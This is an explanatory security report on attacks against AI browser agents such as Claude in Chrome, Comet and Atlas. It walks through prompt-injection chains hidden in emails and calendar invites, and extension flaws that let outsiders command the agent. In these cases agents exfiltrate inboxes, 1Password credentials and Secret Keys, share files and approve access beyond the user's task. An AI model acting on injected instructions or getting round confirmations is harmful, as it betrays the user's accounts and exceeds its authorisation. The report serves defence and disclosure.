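Zenity Labs describes an attack on Claude in Chrome that began with an email that looked like an invitation to coffee. When the user asked Claude to summarise the latest emails, text hidden in the message led Claude to run the researchers' script in the open Gmail page. The script used the logged-in session to fetch the contents of the inbox and sent them to the researchers' server. Claude then gave the user the summary.

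The researchers next had Claude share every file in the user's Google Drive with an account they controlled, with permission to edit. They also did this in the mode that asks for the user's approval. The user saw a reasonable-looking plan to read emails and help with Drive, and approved it. In this step, the script went beyond using the login and read one of the user's Google cookies to authorise its requests. According to Zenity Labs, however, it made those requests from the user's own browser.

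The attacker can still access the shared files after the user changes the password, ends every session or resets two-factor authentication, because those measures protect the user's login and the attacker is using his own. To end that access, the user has to find the unfamiliar name in the sharing settings and remove it.

The researchers then used the mailbox to get into accounts on other services. Suppose the woman with the webmail account also uses Slack, the workplace chat service. The attacker enters her email address on Slack's sign-in page on his own computer, and Slack emails her a confirmation code. The script in her browser, which monitors the inbox, finds the code and sends it to him. He types it in, and Slack starts a session on his computer.

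Zenity Labs carried out this sequence against Slack, using a second copy of Claude on Zenity's server to fill in the sign-in page. On X, it used the password reset instead, and an emailed code again led to a working session token. The third target was Claude's website, which emails users a sign-in link. The victim's account there gave access to their past chats and uploaded files, and to any services connected to Claude, such as a calendar.

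The attacker used one login to steal others. The agent used the Gmail session inside the victim's browser, but the script read the confirmation codes and sent them to the attacker, who used them to start new sessions on his own computer. A confirmation code usually expires within minutes, but a session can last for weeks, and closing the victim's browser does not end it.

This attack works even if the user is signed out of Slack or X in the agent's browser. Keeping the passwords in a well-protected vault does not help either, because the attacker never uses the old password. The attacker needs only the user's email address and access to the mailbox, since many websites let anyone who can read a person's email reset that person's password. An account that also requires proof from a phone app or a hardware key is harder to take over, provided the site still asks for it after a password reset.

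*Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes how the security team at Brave, a rival browser maker, got the Comet browser to fetch one-time passwords from a user's email. Zenity Labs later showed how to use such a code to get a working session on three services. Keeping an agent out of the main email account is therefore probably more important than keeping it out of any single account that depends on that email.

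### What the companies replied

Zenity Labs reported the first problem with Claude in Chrome to Anthropic on December 27, 2025, and the account takeovers on January 12, 2026. HackerOne, the platform that handled the reports, closed the second report as a duplicate the next day. On January 27, Anthropic closed the first report as "informative", a label for reports that are useful but do not call for a specific fix, and said the second was ineligible for its vulnerability disclosure programme. When Zenity Labs published its account in August, it said the vulnerabilities were still there.

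OpenAI received the report on Atlas on January 11, 2026. On February 17 it acknowledged "meaningful risks associated with prompt injection in agentic environments" and said it was working on the problem. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* lists the findings on both products as unpatched, but Antipov writes that OpenAI later strengthened Atlas's defences and extended the same measures to the browser features of the ChatGPT app. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI made the attacks harder without removing their cause. Antipov does not mention a new test, so it is unclear how much harder they became. OpenAI retired Atlas days after the talk, so this now matters for the ChatGPT app.

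Zenity Labs used Perplexity's Comet to read files on the user's computer. Perplexity then blocked the agent's access to those files, but the researchers got around the block twice. Hardy described a similar problem with file permissions at Tymshare, where rules for particular cases kept multiplying and each new restriction broke some legitimate program.

CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* reports that, across all five products, some companies issued fixes and others said the behaviour was intended, but it doesn't say which company took which position. The second position has some merit, because the attacks on Atlas used features that worked as designed, and Zenity Labs itself says there was no single bug to fix. But OpenAI's block on the purchase button stopped researchers who had beaten every other safeguard. A company can therefore limit what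 a misled agent does, even if it can't prevent the agent from being misled.

Zenity sells protection for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in these findings, and it closed a $125 million funding round around the time of the conference. The demonstrations show that the attacks are possible, but they are not evidence of real victims, and measuring how often the attacks succeed would take repeated trials. An AI-generated entry in the incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, classes the WhatsApp messages as realised harm but also describes the attack as a proof of concept.

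### What the site's logs show

If a manipulated agent buys a tablet for a stranger and the user complains, the shop will probably check its logs. These typically record the time of each request, the network address it came from, the browser used and the account that the session cookie belongs to. When the agent works in the user's own browser, all of these match the user's earlier visits. The log may show a new delivery address, but customers also enter new addresses when they send presents.

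*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) explains why websites have trouble recognising agents from such records. Many agents run in browsers based on Chromium, the software underneath Chrome, and identify themselves in the same general terms. Those that run on the user's device also send their traffic through the user's home network. Some companies have their agents sign requests cryptographically, but this is voluntary.

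An agent behaves differently from a person once it is on the page. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria built a test website and had seven agents, including Atlas, Comet and Claude in Chrome, book flights, shop and post in a forum. They ran 1,000 trials with each agent and collected 546 from 56 students for comparison. Some agents pasted whole passages instead of typing them, clicked buttons without first moving the mouse across the screen, or scrolled in sudden jumps. A classifier trained on the results detected all seven agents, while the bot detection sold by Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, caught only one.

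A website could therefore record this behaviour and learn that an agent placed the order. This would not settle the complaint, because an agent types and scrolls the same way whether it is following the user's instructions or a stranger's. The stranger's instructions were in text that the agent read beforehand, often on another website, and the shop has no record of that text. The agent's history of the task would be more useful evidence, if the user or the agent's developer has kept it.

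The attack should leave clearer traces in the stolen accounts. When the attacker enters the emailed code on his own computer, Slack can record an unfamiliar device and network address. The victim may then see a session she doesn't recognise in her Slack account settings. Gmail, where the attack began, would still show only requests from her own browser.

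## How can an agent be led to reveal stored passwords?

Zenity Labs took over accounts through a Gmail inbox without learning the old passwords, but a password vault can give an attacker the passwords themselves. In late 2025 the same team got Perplexity's Comet browser to open a user's 1Password vault and send out a login. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser*, published in March 2026, also describes a longer version of the attack that gave the attacker control of the whole vault. Neither version broke 1Password's encryption, which protects against a different kind of attack.

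### What the two secrets protect

1Password derives the key to a vault from two secrets. One is the account password, formerly called the master password, which the user memorises. The other is the Secret Key, a long random string that the user's device generates at sign-up. Reading the vault requires both secrets and a copy of the encrypted data, according to *Account password and Secret Key*, a chapter of 1Password's security design paper.

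1Password puts the average account password at about 40 bits of entropy, which corresponds to roughly a trillion equally likely passwords. An attacker with enough computers might try them all. The Secret Key contains 26 random characters, each from a set of 31, so the number of possible keys is

31^26 ≈ 2^128.8

which is far too many to search. Suppose a thief copies everything on 1Password's servers. He can't even test his guesses at a password, because without the Secret Key a correct guess fails just as a wrong one does. If he steals the user's laptop instead, he may find the Secret Key on it, but he still lacks the password.

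Both secrets stop someone who has only the encrypted data from decrypting it. They don't protect against someone who operates the browser after the user has unlocked the vault, as a browser agent does.

In the configuration that Zenity Labs tested, the 1Password extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours by default, which matches 1Password's "Balanced" preset for Mac and Windows. Under "Convenient" the vault locks and unlocks with the device, and under "Strict" it locks whenever it is not in use. The extension also locks when the user quits the browser, and users can set it to lock after a certain number of minutes without keyboard, mouse or trackpad activity. That timer gives little protection if the user keeps typing in another window while the agent works.

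### From an invitation to a web request

1Password's extension became available in Comet in September 2025. *1Password now available in Comet, the AI-powered browser by Perplexity* (Srinivas, 2025) lists the company's principles for AI, including that "raw credentials should never enter the LLM context". The extension would fill a password into the page without the language model behind the agent receiving it. Less than seven weeks later, Zenity Labs reported a way for the model to get the password from the vault's own website.

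The attack began with a calendar invitation. Its description had ordinary meeting details at the top and the injected instructions further down, where few people would scroll. When the user asked Comet to handle the meeting, it read the whole description. An email or a shared document could also have carried the instructions.

Comet then went to 1Password.com, where customers can manage their vaults. At the time, an unlocked extension signed the user in there automatically. In an advisory on a separate problem, 1Password explains that the sign-in page requests authentication details from the extension, which responds only to pages on a list of the company's own addresses. This check blocks lookalike sites, but Comet passed it because it had opened the real site. The company has since shortened the list, but that does not affect an agent on the real sign-in page.

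The vault's website masks passwords but has a control for revealing them. Comet searched for an entry, opened it and revealed the password, which it could read because the page then displayed it as plain text. In Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests a few months later, Comet could not read a word hidden behind dots in a password field.

Comet sent the username and password to the researchers by opening a web address on their server that contained both. A browser sends the address to the server when it loads a page, so the researchers' server was able to record the login. The same-origin policy does not prevent this, because the attacker doesn't need to read any response. Browsers can't simply block addresses that contain data, because search engines receive queries the same way. Zenity Labs notes that the request needed no further permission and looked like routine browsing.

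In a single task, Comet used a login to enter the vault, read a secret and copied it elsewhere. It worked in its side panel while the user looked at the calendar, then reported that it had dealt with the meeting.

Zenity Labs published a recording of the demonstration but did not report how often the attack works. 1Password reviewed the scenario and did not dispute that it was possible.

### Taking over the vault

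The longer attack used the same kind of invitation but sent Comet to the account settings to change the vault's password. The extension filled in the current password, and Comet replaced it with one the attacker had chosen. After a password change, 1Password prompts the user to download an Emergency Kit, a document that contains the Secret Key and is meant to be kept in case a device is lost. Comet sent the key and the account's email address out in another web request.

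The attacker could now sign in from his own computer. The attack did not require revealing the old password to Comet. Websites require the current password before a risky step to confirm that the account's owner is present, but an unlocked password manager can fill it in for anyone using the browser. The Secret Key was still impossible to guess, but the attacker did not need to guess it because the website had supplied it.

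Two-factor authentication would have stopped the takeover. If the user has turned it on, 1Password requires a code to sign in on a new device, and the attacker would have had the password and the Secret Key but not the code from the owner's phone. The owner might still have been left with a vault password he didn't know and that 1Password has no way to reset. 1Password advises customers to keep the codes for their 1Password account in a different app. Browser agents add a reason to do so, since an agent inside the vault might find a code kept there.

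Company sign-on, in which employees use one work login for many services, would also have prevented the takeover. Zenity Labs explains that employees with this sign-on cannot reset their vault password without an administrator's approval. 1Password's *Find your Secret Key or Setup Code* says that their accounts also have no Emergency Kit. The attacker would also have had to sign in from a new device, which the user must authorise from a device 1Password already trusts, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *1Password*, a guide for its staff and students.

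Neither measure stops the theft of individual logins, because the agent reads them in a session the user has already opened. The settings that do stop it were all optional when Zenity Labs published its findings.

| Safeguard | Stops theft of one login | Stops takeover of the vault | On by default in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second factor for the 1Password account | No | Yes | No |
| Company sign-on | No | Yes | Only if an employer has set it up |
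| Automatic sign-in off and "Ask before filling" on for logins | Yes | Yes | No |
| Comet's agent blocked on 1Password's website | Yes | Yes | No |

Zenity Labs recommends both turning off automatic sign-in in 1Password and turning on "Ask before filling". With automatic sign-in off, the website no longer logs the agent in by itself, but the extension might still fill in a sign-in form. With "Ask before filling" on, the user must first approve the filling in a pop-up that the agent cannot see.

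### Four months of fixes

Zenity Labs reported the attack to both companies on November 3, 2025. 1Password began investigating the next day and concluded on November 24 that the behaviour was not a vulnerability in its product, although the report had contributed to changes it was planning. Perplexity acknowledged the problem on December 4. 1Password published an advisory on January 30, 2026, Perplexity introduced its measures on February 13, and Zenity made the attack public on March 3.

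Zenity Labs credits 1Password with introducing two settings in response, but only one was new. *December 2025 at 1Password* (1P_SimonH, 2025), a monthly roundup by one of the company's community managers, announced the switch for automatic sign-in that month. "Ask before filling" already existed in September 2025, when a 1Password employee explained where to find it in a forum thread, *Setting for 1Password at Home on Firefox Browser* (2025), after a customer complained about the confirmation boxes. The complaint suggests why the company was reluctant to turn the boxes on for everyone.

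According to Zenity Labs, Perplexity improved Comet's detection of prompt injections like this one, made the agent stricter about asking the user before sensitive actions, and added a blocklist of websites where the agent is disabled. Zenity Labs expects attackers to find new wording that gets past the detector, and it warns that people who see many confirmation requests start to approve them without reading. It considers the blocklist the strongest measure because the browser enforces it even when the model has been deceived. Adding 1Password to the blocklist would have protected a user from the whole attack.

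But the user had to know about the risk and add the site. Perplexity was stricter about Comet's access to local files, which Zenity Labs had exploited in a related attack. According to The Decoder's *A calendar invite is all it took to hijack Perplexity's Comet browser*, the block on files was active by default, while the protections for the vault depended on users changing their settings.

### The argument over fault

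Hall and Sen (2026), in *Security advisory for AI-assisted browsing interactions with the 1Password browser extension*, call the problem an "ecosystem-level risk". They stress that the attack did not bypass 1Password's security controls and that an agent can do only what the signed-in user could do. According to a Zenity press release (2026), 1Password traced the root cause to how Perplexity's browser carries out tasks. In the same release, Zenity's Michael Bargury calls the weakness inherent in agentic systems.

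The release also says that Perplexity had addressed the underlying problem before publication. That is more favorable than the account of Zenity's own researchers, who wrote that detection alone was unreliable and that the strongest protection was off by default.

1Password has a good case on encryption. Comet accepted a stranger's text as part of the user's request, and no password manager can fix that. But some of the limits Hall and Sen list are less reassuring than they sound. They note that the extension fills logins only on matching sites, but this doesn't protect a password that the vault's website displays. They also note that the extension can't export a whole vault at once, but in the takeover the attacker could sign in and read everything.

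Automatic sign-in was also 1Password's own feature. Srinivas had written that filling a credential would depend on an "explicitly user driven action", yet the extension signed Comet in to the vault without any user action. Zenity Labs agrees that the attack was not specific to 1Password and praises both companies' cooperation, but it criticizes the defaults: "The mitigations are opt-in. The risk is opt-out." This criticism seems fair because, although Perplexity is responsible for the agent's mistake, either company could have stopped the attack for all its customers by changing one default.

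The advisory also recommends shorter unlock periods and locking the extension before browsing untrusted content, though few people would think of their own calendar as untrusted. Employers can do more, since 1Password lets administrators of business accounts decide whether staff may use automatic sign-in and whether they can download an Emergency Kit.

### The defaults since then

1Password later went further than its advisory and disabled automatic sign-in to its website. In July 2026 a customer noticed that the feature was missing from the extension and asked about it on the company's forum (hegguardo, 2026, *'Unlock 1Password.com using the extension' function missing*). An employee replied that the change was temporary and that customers would have to unlock the website manually. The support team had told the customer that it was adding safeguards and hoped to bring the feature back. Neither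 reply mentions Comet, so 1Password may have had other reasons, but the change removed the step that had let Comet in.

The 1Password extension changed in two more ways on August 11, according to *1Password in the browser 8.12.32* (1P_SimonH, 2026). It now prevents automatic sign-in to the vault's website during Agentic Mode and blocks attempts to paste the Secret Key into a website. 1Password describes Agentic Mode as part of 1Password for Claude, a later design that fills in approved logins without showing them to the agent, so the mode may not protect people who use Comet's agent. The paste block would probably not have stopped the takeover either, because Comet sent the key out in a web address.

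Brandon's official release notes in *1Password in the browser* do not mention automatic sign-in returning in any version up to 8.12.48, released on December 1, 2026. A customer with an up-to-date extension is therefore better protected against this attack than in March, even without changing any settings. Confirmation before filling a login is still optional, according to 1Password's *Manage autofill confirmation prompts*.

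### Autofill and secrets on ordinary pages

An agent can also get a saved password from a login form that the password manager has filled in. This exposes less at a time than the vault's website does, because the agent has to visit each site separately. On the vault's website, the agent can search all the user's accounts in one place and see items that nobody would fill into a login form, such as notes and recovery codes.

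In an August 2025 advisory, 1Password considered a similar risk, clickjacking, in which a hostile page tricks a person into clicking something they cannot see. 1Password concluded that an attacker who triggers autofill this way can't read the login without also compromising the genuine site, because the extension fills it only there. An agent that can read masked fields, as Claude in Chrome and Atlas's agent mode could, weakens this argument because it can read the login on the genuine site without anyone compromising it. 1Password generally treats autofill's protection as ending once the login is filled, and the agent reads the page after that. A browser's built-in password manager has the same limit.

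Autofill can also misplace a password without an attacker. In November 2026, 1Password fixed a fault that could put a password in the web address if the extension signed the user in before the page had finished loading. An agent that can list a tab's requests or read the browsing history could then find the password.

Some secrets are on ordinary web pages rather than in a password manager. A developer may have left an API key in a file in a private code repository. An agent signed in to the developer's account can open the file and read the key as plain text. An outsider with access to the repository, like the one Atlas added in Zenity's August demonstration, could read the key from their own account.

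Moving keys from a repository into a vault removes them from pages that a coding agent routinely opens, but this helps only if the agent can't open the vault. Developers can cancel and replace a leaked key if they learn of the leak.

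## Can other extensions or websites take command of the agent?

The attacks described so far depend on a model treating a stranger's text as part of the user's request. An attacker can also exploit ordinary software faults to send the agent instructions through the channel meant for the user, which gives the model much less basis for rejecting them. Training the model to ignore instructions in web pages doesn't help here. According to *Security Check-in Quick Hits* (Trent, 2026), the researchers behind one such attack call it "Prompt Forcing" to distinguish it from prompt injection.

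An agent often has to communicate with its developer's website. Anthropic's Chrome extension, for instance, accepted messages from claude.ai so that a demonstration for new users could start a task in the browser. Anyone who could send such a message could give Claude a task. Between December 2025 and May 2026, three security companies reported faults in how the extension decided which messages and clicks to trust.

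### ShadowPrompt

Koi, which sells software for monitoring browser extensions, reported the first fault, ShadowPrompt, to Anthropic on December 26, 2025. The extension, which had more than 3 million users, accepted tasks from claude.ai and all its subdomains. One subdomain hosted CAPTCHAs made by Arkose Labs. An old version of a CAPTCHA that was still online had a cross-site scripting flaw that the current version lacked.

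A hostile website could load the old puzzle in an invisible frame, run a script inside it and send Claude a task from there. The user only had to visit the site. In Koi's demonstration, the attacker stole a token that gave lasting access to the user's Gmail, Google Drive and contacts. The same-origin policy still stopped the script from reading Gmail directly, but the extension could read it.

Anthropic confirmed the problem within a day. On January 15 it released a version of the extension that accepts messages only from the exact address claude.ai, and Koi verified that the attack no longer worked. Arkose Labs fixed the puzzle on February 19, which also protected people with older versions of the extension. Koi advises users to check that they have version 1.0.41 or later.

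Anthropic did not respond this way to Zenity Labs' report on the same extension a day later. Koi had found a missing check that a programmer could add, but no single code change stops a model from mistaking an email for an instruction, which probably explains the different responses.

### Borrowed permissions

Suppose the woman with the webmail account installs a small extension that changes the colours of claude.ai. It has no access to any other site, so it can't read her mail. She also has Claude in Chrome, which can read and click on her mail site. If the small extension can give Claude orders, it can use Claude's permissions without requesting them.

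LayerX, a browser security company, showed in April 2026 that another extension can command Claude, using a flaw known as ClaudeBleed. The fix for the earlier ShadowPrompt flaw had made Claude's extension accept messages only from claude.ai, but another extension can run a script inside the claude.ai page, where the script looks like the site's own code. LayerX's test extension requested no special permissions and only declared that it would run a script on that page. It used Claude to share a private Google Drive file with an outsider and copy source code from a private GitHub repository. It also had Claude summarise the user's last five emails, send the summary to an outsider and delete the sent message.

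LayerX thinks such an extension would probably pass a store's review because it requests such limited permissions. A user who checks permissions before installing would also have difficulty spotting the risk, since the request doesn't mention Gmail or GitHub.

Claude asked for confirmation before sensitive steps, but this gave little protection because the attacking extension could answer. Claude also did not reliably connect an approval to the action it was meant to authorise. LayerX got past some of Claude's refusals because they depended on what the page displayed, which an extension with edit access to the page can change.

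Anthropic replied on April 28 that it already knew of the issue and would remove the feature that received the messages. The next version, 1.0.70, released on May 6, kept the feature but added an approval step in Claude's side panel, which another extension cannot click. LayerX found that this step did not apply when the user had chosen "Act without asking", which lets Claude work without confirmations. It also found that an extension could open a second panel that behaved like that mode, even if the user had chosen the cautious setting.

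LayerX recommends that claude.ai sign its messages so the extension can authenticate them. This may not help much, because a script running as part of the page can probably sign messages too. Removing the feature, as Anthropic had said it would, seems more reliable.

### The simulated click

Anthropic also responded to ClaudeBleed by limiting the extension to pre-approved tasks, according to IANS Research's *Unpatched Claude for Chrome Flaw Could Give Attackers Access to Gmail, Calendar* (2026). An outsider who reached the extension could no longer write a task but could still try to start a pre-approved one.

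The security company Manifold Security found that another browser extension could start preset tasks in Claude's extension. A user normally starts these tasks by clicking on them in claude.ai. Browsers record whether a click came from a person or a script, but Claude's extension never checked that record, so another extension could simulate the click. TechRadar reported that it could start any of nine tasks this way. One of these tasks reads the user's Gmail, and the flaws Manifold described could also expose Google Docs documents and calendar entries.

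In the default mode, the user must still click an approval box before Claude reads any mail. The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, reported that Manifold rates the flaw's severity 7.7 out of 10 in this mode and 9.6 if the user has enabled "Act without asking", because the task then runs silently. Manifold also reported a second flaw that could open Claude's panel directly in the mode without confirmations.

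The simulated click gives an attacker less than ClaudeBleed did. Starting the Gmail task brings the user's mail into Claude's side panel, but LayerX found that scripts in the page cannot read that panel, so an attacker would probably need another step to extract the mail.

Manifold reported both flaws on May 21, and Anthropic acknowledged them the next day. Both were still present in version 1.0.80, released on July 7, after eight updates. The researchers say that one line of code that rejects clicks from scripts would fix the first flaw.

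*Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model* (Borah, September 2026) described ShadowPrompt and ClaudeBleed as closed. Koi's retest supports this for ShadowPrompt. For ClaudeBleed, Borah cites no test after the one in which researchers bypassed the partial fix and does not mention the simulated click. So leaving Claude in its default mode is still worthwhile, but the flaws that open a panel without confirmations make that setting less dependable.

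### BragJack

In September 2026, Forever Security, a device-security company, showed that a single extension could reach the built-in AI of five products, an attack it called BragJack. This suggests that faults like the three in Claude's extension are not limited to one company.

The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) reports that in all five products, the part of the agent inside the browser accepts commands from one trusted web page, such as perplexity.ai for Comet. Forever Security's extension inserted code into the trusted page and sent commands from there. It needed two common permissions, one to change web pages, which ad blockers also use, and one to change network traffic.

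| Product | Extension could direct the agent | Other access gained | Bounty | Publicly recorded fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome with Gemini | No | Local files, camera, microphone, screenshots, browser profile | $7,000 | January 2026 |
| Comet | Yes | Local files, browsing history, screenshots, browser profile | $7,000 | None |
| Edge with Copilot | Yes | None listed | $5,000 | July 2026 |
| Opera Neon | Yes | None listed | $900 | None |
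| Claude in Chrome | Yes | None listed | $600 | None |

In one demonstration, an agent summarised the user's emails and sent them out. Forever Security considers Comet the worst case because its agent had the broadest powers. In Chrome, the extension never controlled the agent, but it gained access to files and the camera, which an extension normally can't reach by changing web pages.

An attacker gains less from taking over the agent when the target is the user's online accounts. An extension that can change every page, such as an ad blocker, can already read a webmail inbox and press Send. Controlling the agent adds little beyond saving the attacker from writing code for each site. An extension restricted to the agent's trusted page gains much more, as ClaudeBleed showed.

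The Chrome flaw was the oldest of the five. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported it to Google and helped with the fix, which Google released in early January 2026. The US cybersecurity agency CISA rated the flaw's severity 8.8 out of 10.

Microsoft fixed the Edge flaw on July 2 in version 150.0.4078.48, and the official record rates its severity at only 4.2. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-55945* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a timing fault that lets an authorised attacker disclose information locally, but does not mention extensions or AI. Microsoft classes the flaw as information disclosure and notes that customers have to take action. An administrator relying on these descriptions would not learn that an extension might be able to direct the agent.

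For Comet, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome, the evidence is Forever Security's own account. The bounties suggest that the companies took the reports seriously but don't show that they fixed the flaws. Forever Security reported no real attacks, and all its demonstrations required the user to have the malicious extension already.

### What remains after a patch

Borah, who works for the AI security company Akto, distinguishes software faults from the authority an agent has while it works. A patch can fix a fault, but the agent keeps the authority it needs to do its job. Claude in Chrome could still open Gmail after Anthropic fixed ShadowPrompt, and within four months LayerX had found another way to make it do so. Trail of Bits makes a related point about agentic browsers, tracing their vulnerabilities to inadequate isolation between the agent and the sites it visits.

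Patches still reduce the number of people who can attempt an attack. Before January, any website could have used ShadowPrompt, while the later attacks on Claude required an extension in the same browser. Users can further limit attacks through extensions by running the agent in a separate browser profile with no other extensions. Borah also advises companies to keep email, cloud administration and source code out of that profile.

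In a newer case, a browser extension gave commands to an agent outside the browser. Claude Desktop, Anthropic's app, can run commands on the user's computer, and its Dispatch feature lets people send it tasks from a phone. The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) reported in November that Dispatch also accepted tasks from an ordinary signed-in session on claude.ai. Forever Security's test extension used that session to have Claude install a software package. Claude did not install it right away, but did so after a further message in the user's name.

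Claude's requests for approval appeared in the web page, which the extension controlled, so the extension approved them itself. The package then opened the Calculator app, a harmless stand-in for malware. The researchers say an extension on a home computer could also reach a work laptop signed in to the same Claude account, but they have not demonstrated this.

Anthropic accepted the report as valid in May and closed it as a duplicate of a problem it had found internally. According to the researchers, the company said in October that it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of that month. The attack still worked in early November. Dispatch was closed to new users by then, but some existing customers could keep using it "for now". The researchers wrote that Anthropic was retiring the feature "but not the design behind it". They say two other Claude features allow the same attack, though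 they have not published a test of either.

### Malware that needs no agent

An attacker who can run code on the computer has less need to control the agent. Malware that runs with the user's rights can often open the files where the browser keeps its cookies and saved passwords, and decrypt them the way the browser does. It can also record what the user types. *Chrome and Edge browsers hijacked by KREMLIN malware* (Fadilpašić, September 2026) describes malware that steals credentials and session tokens from both browsers. Uninstalling every browser agent would not stop such malware. Some websites tie a session to one device, which makes a copied cookie less useful elsewhere, but malware on that device may still be able to use the login there.

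Malicious extensions can steal credentials without an agent. *19 browser extensions were caught stripping browser security to steal passwords* (Cubbins, 2026) describes extensions for Chrome and Edge that disabled security controls, injected code into pages and collected saved logins. These extensions had broad access of their own. ClaudeBleed matters because it gave similar access to an extension that had almost none.

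Browser agents may also make it easier for such extensions to get into the browser. Microsoft investigated malicious extensions that copied the branding and permission requests of popular AI assistants. In some cases, agentic browsers downloaded these extensions without the user's explicit approval.

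## How often do attacks on browser agents succeed?

Published success rates for attacks on browser agents range from zero to 100 percent. Much of the spread comes from which model the testers chose, which safeguards they left on, which attack they used and how many attempts they allowed.

A demonstration, such as Zenity's researchers ordering a tablet through Atlas, shows only that an attack can work. Even a well-measured success rate isn't enough to estimate how many people have lost a password or a file, because that number also depends on how often attackers try.

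Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, reported that all six AI browsers and extensions LayerX tested leaked credentials, and that some of their makers had not fixed the problem. This count of products doesn't measure how often the attack succeeds, since an attack that worked once in fifty tries would produce the same result if the testers kept trying.

LayerX, Zenity and Koi sell protection against the kinds of attack they publish. They have little reason to write up failed attacks, so nobody can calculate a success rate from their demonstrations. The agents' developers publish many of the measured rates, and they have an interest in those rates being low.

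### Four agents in 2025

In an early attempt to measure how often attacks succeed, Shapira and colleagues built a website about European cities, posted malicious comments and images on it, and gave four agents ordinary tasks such as summarising a page. Do Browser was an extension in the user's own browser, Browser Use opened a fresh browser on the user's device, and OpenOperator and OpenAI's Operator ran on remote computers.

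The researchers described nine kinds of harm, three of which require a login or a saved password.

| Harm | What the agent needs |
|---|---|
| Reading private data, such as messages or financial statements | A login or saved password |
| Taking over an account | A saved password, or a login that allows a password reset |
| Posting, buying or sending email as the user | A login or saved password |
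| Switching on the camera or microphone | Permission the user has already given a site |
| Stealing local files | Access to the disk |
| Abandoning the task | Nothing extra |
| Repeating an action endlessly | Nothing extra |
| Going to a site the attacker chose | Nothing extra |
| Giving the user false information | Nothing extra |

The paper's headline success rate is 80 to 100 percent, measured on Browser Use, which starts without the user's logins. The researchers ran 20 trials for each combination of harm and model, and the models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Attacks that disrupted the task or sent the agent to another site succeeded 90 to 100 percent of the time, while those that stole files or posted on social media succeeded 80 to 100 percent.

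Sixteen successes in 20 trials is 80 percent, but with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 94 percent. The researchers also had to adjust some of the harder attacks for particular models, so the figures apply to an attacker who can practise first.

The password theft was a demonstration on Do Browser, not part of those trials. The browser filled in a saved Facebook password, and the agent unmasked it and sent it to the researchers' server. The demonstration shows that an agent in a logged-in browser could steal a password, but the 80 to 100 percent figure doesn't measure how often such theft succeeds.

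Operator was harder to misuse. OpenAI had trained its model to resist such attacks, and Operator usually asked the user before submitting anything. But the researchers got it to post an embarrassing comment in the user's name after the user had asked it to handle the whole task alone. All these results are from tests of 2025 software, and the models tested are several generations old.

### Granting access the task never named

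In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen measured misuse in which an agent gives an outsider standing access to an account, which can outlast the agent's task. In June 2026, he tested agents based on Browser Use on a small set of websites he had built on his own computer. The agents ran on GPT-5.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and received each page as text.

In one scenario, the user asked for a summary of a page about billing exports. A two-sentence note on the page claimed that an access request was holding up the work. The agent followed a link to a second site and approved the request, which gave a third party's app access to the user's account.

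In the other scenario, the user asked the agent to complete the pending setup tasks in a guide. The guide listed an outside server, and the agent registered it as a webhook, an address to which a service automatically sends data. The server would then have received the account's billing events.

Without a defence, the attack succeeded in all 73 runs, 53 with the access request and 20 with the webhook. When Hossen replaced the note with a harmless one, the agents did not attempt the action in any of 92 runs, so they were responding to the note rather than approving whatever they came across.

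The 73 runs repeated two notes on a handful of pages, so the agents' consistency does not show that every such note works. On a different version of the pages, an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, approved the request in only 4 of 10 runs. When the note was less direct and in small print, Haiku approved the request in 4 of 10 runs and GPT-5.4 in none. The agents had none of the injection safeguards that companies add to their products, and the test site did not ask for a password before the approval.

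In these attacks, the agent used a login but did not read any secret. Hossen's server only recorded the approval, whereas a real service would normally give the approved app its own token, which the app could use after the agent had finished.

He also compared two defences in the access scenario, using Haiku. In one, the model was instructed that only the user's task could authorise a grant. In the other, the service checked each request against a list of what the user had authorised.

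| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate approvals completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Instruction to the model | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Check by the service | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The instruction had appeared much more effective on an earlier version of the pages, where only 1 attack in 10 succeeded. Those pages marked the note as untrusted in their code and used standard consent-screen wording. The two versions differed in several ways, so Hossen could not isolate the cause, but the model may have been relying on labels that a real attacker would not supply.

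Across both scenarios and both models, the service's check rejected the request in all 70 attack runs and allowed the action in all 73 runs where the user had asked for it. The attacks still fooled the agents, which sent the request in every attack run and often retried after a rejection, making 103 requests in all. In a further test, the user authorised access to one account, but the page's request was for a different one. Haiku tried to approve the wrong account in 5 of 5 runs, and the service stopped it each time. GPT-5.5 noticed the mismatch in all 8 runs.

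These results depend on the service having a correct list. In the test, Hossen either supplied the list directly or used simple software to produce it from a few fixed forms of request. Software that had to interpret ordinary requests would make mistakes. A real service would also need to recognise that an agent was using the session and receive the list through a channel that web pages cannot alter.

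The check also left the attacker's text in the agent's report. In 49 of the 53 runs where the service blocked an access request, the agent's final answer listed approving the request as a next step for the user.

### What the developers publish

Anthropic has published success rates for attacks on browser agents since it began piloting its Chrome extension in August 2025. Willison (2025) reports in *Piloting Claude for Chrome* that the company tried 123 attacks on the extension in a mode that let it act without asking the user. The attacks succeeded 23.6 percent of the time without special protections and 11.2 percent with them. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, called the lower figure "still a catastrophic failure rate".

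By May 2026 the success rate with safeguards was far lower. VentureBeat reported that attacks on a browser agent using Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5 percent of attempts without safeguards and 0.5 percent with them. Those figures are for the model with "thinking" on, meaning it reasons before it answers. With thinking off and safeguards on, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 test environments.

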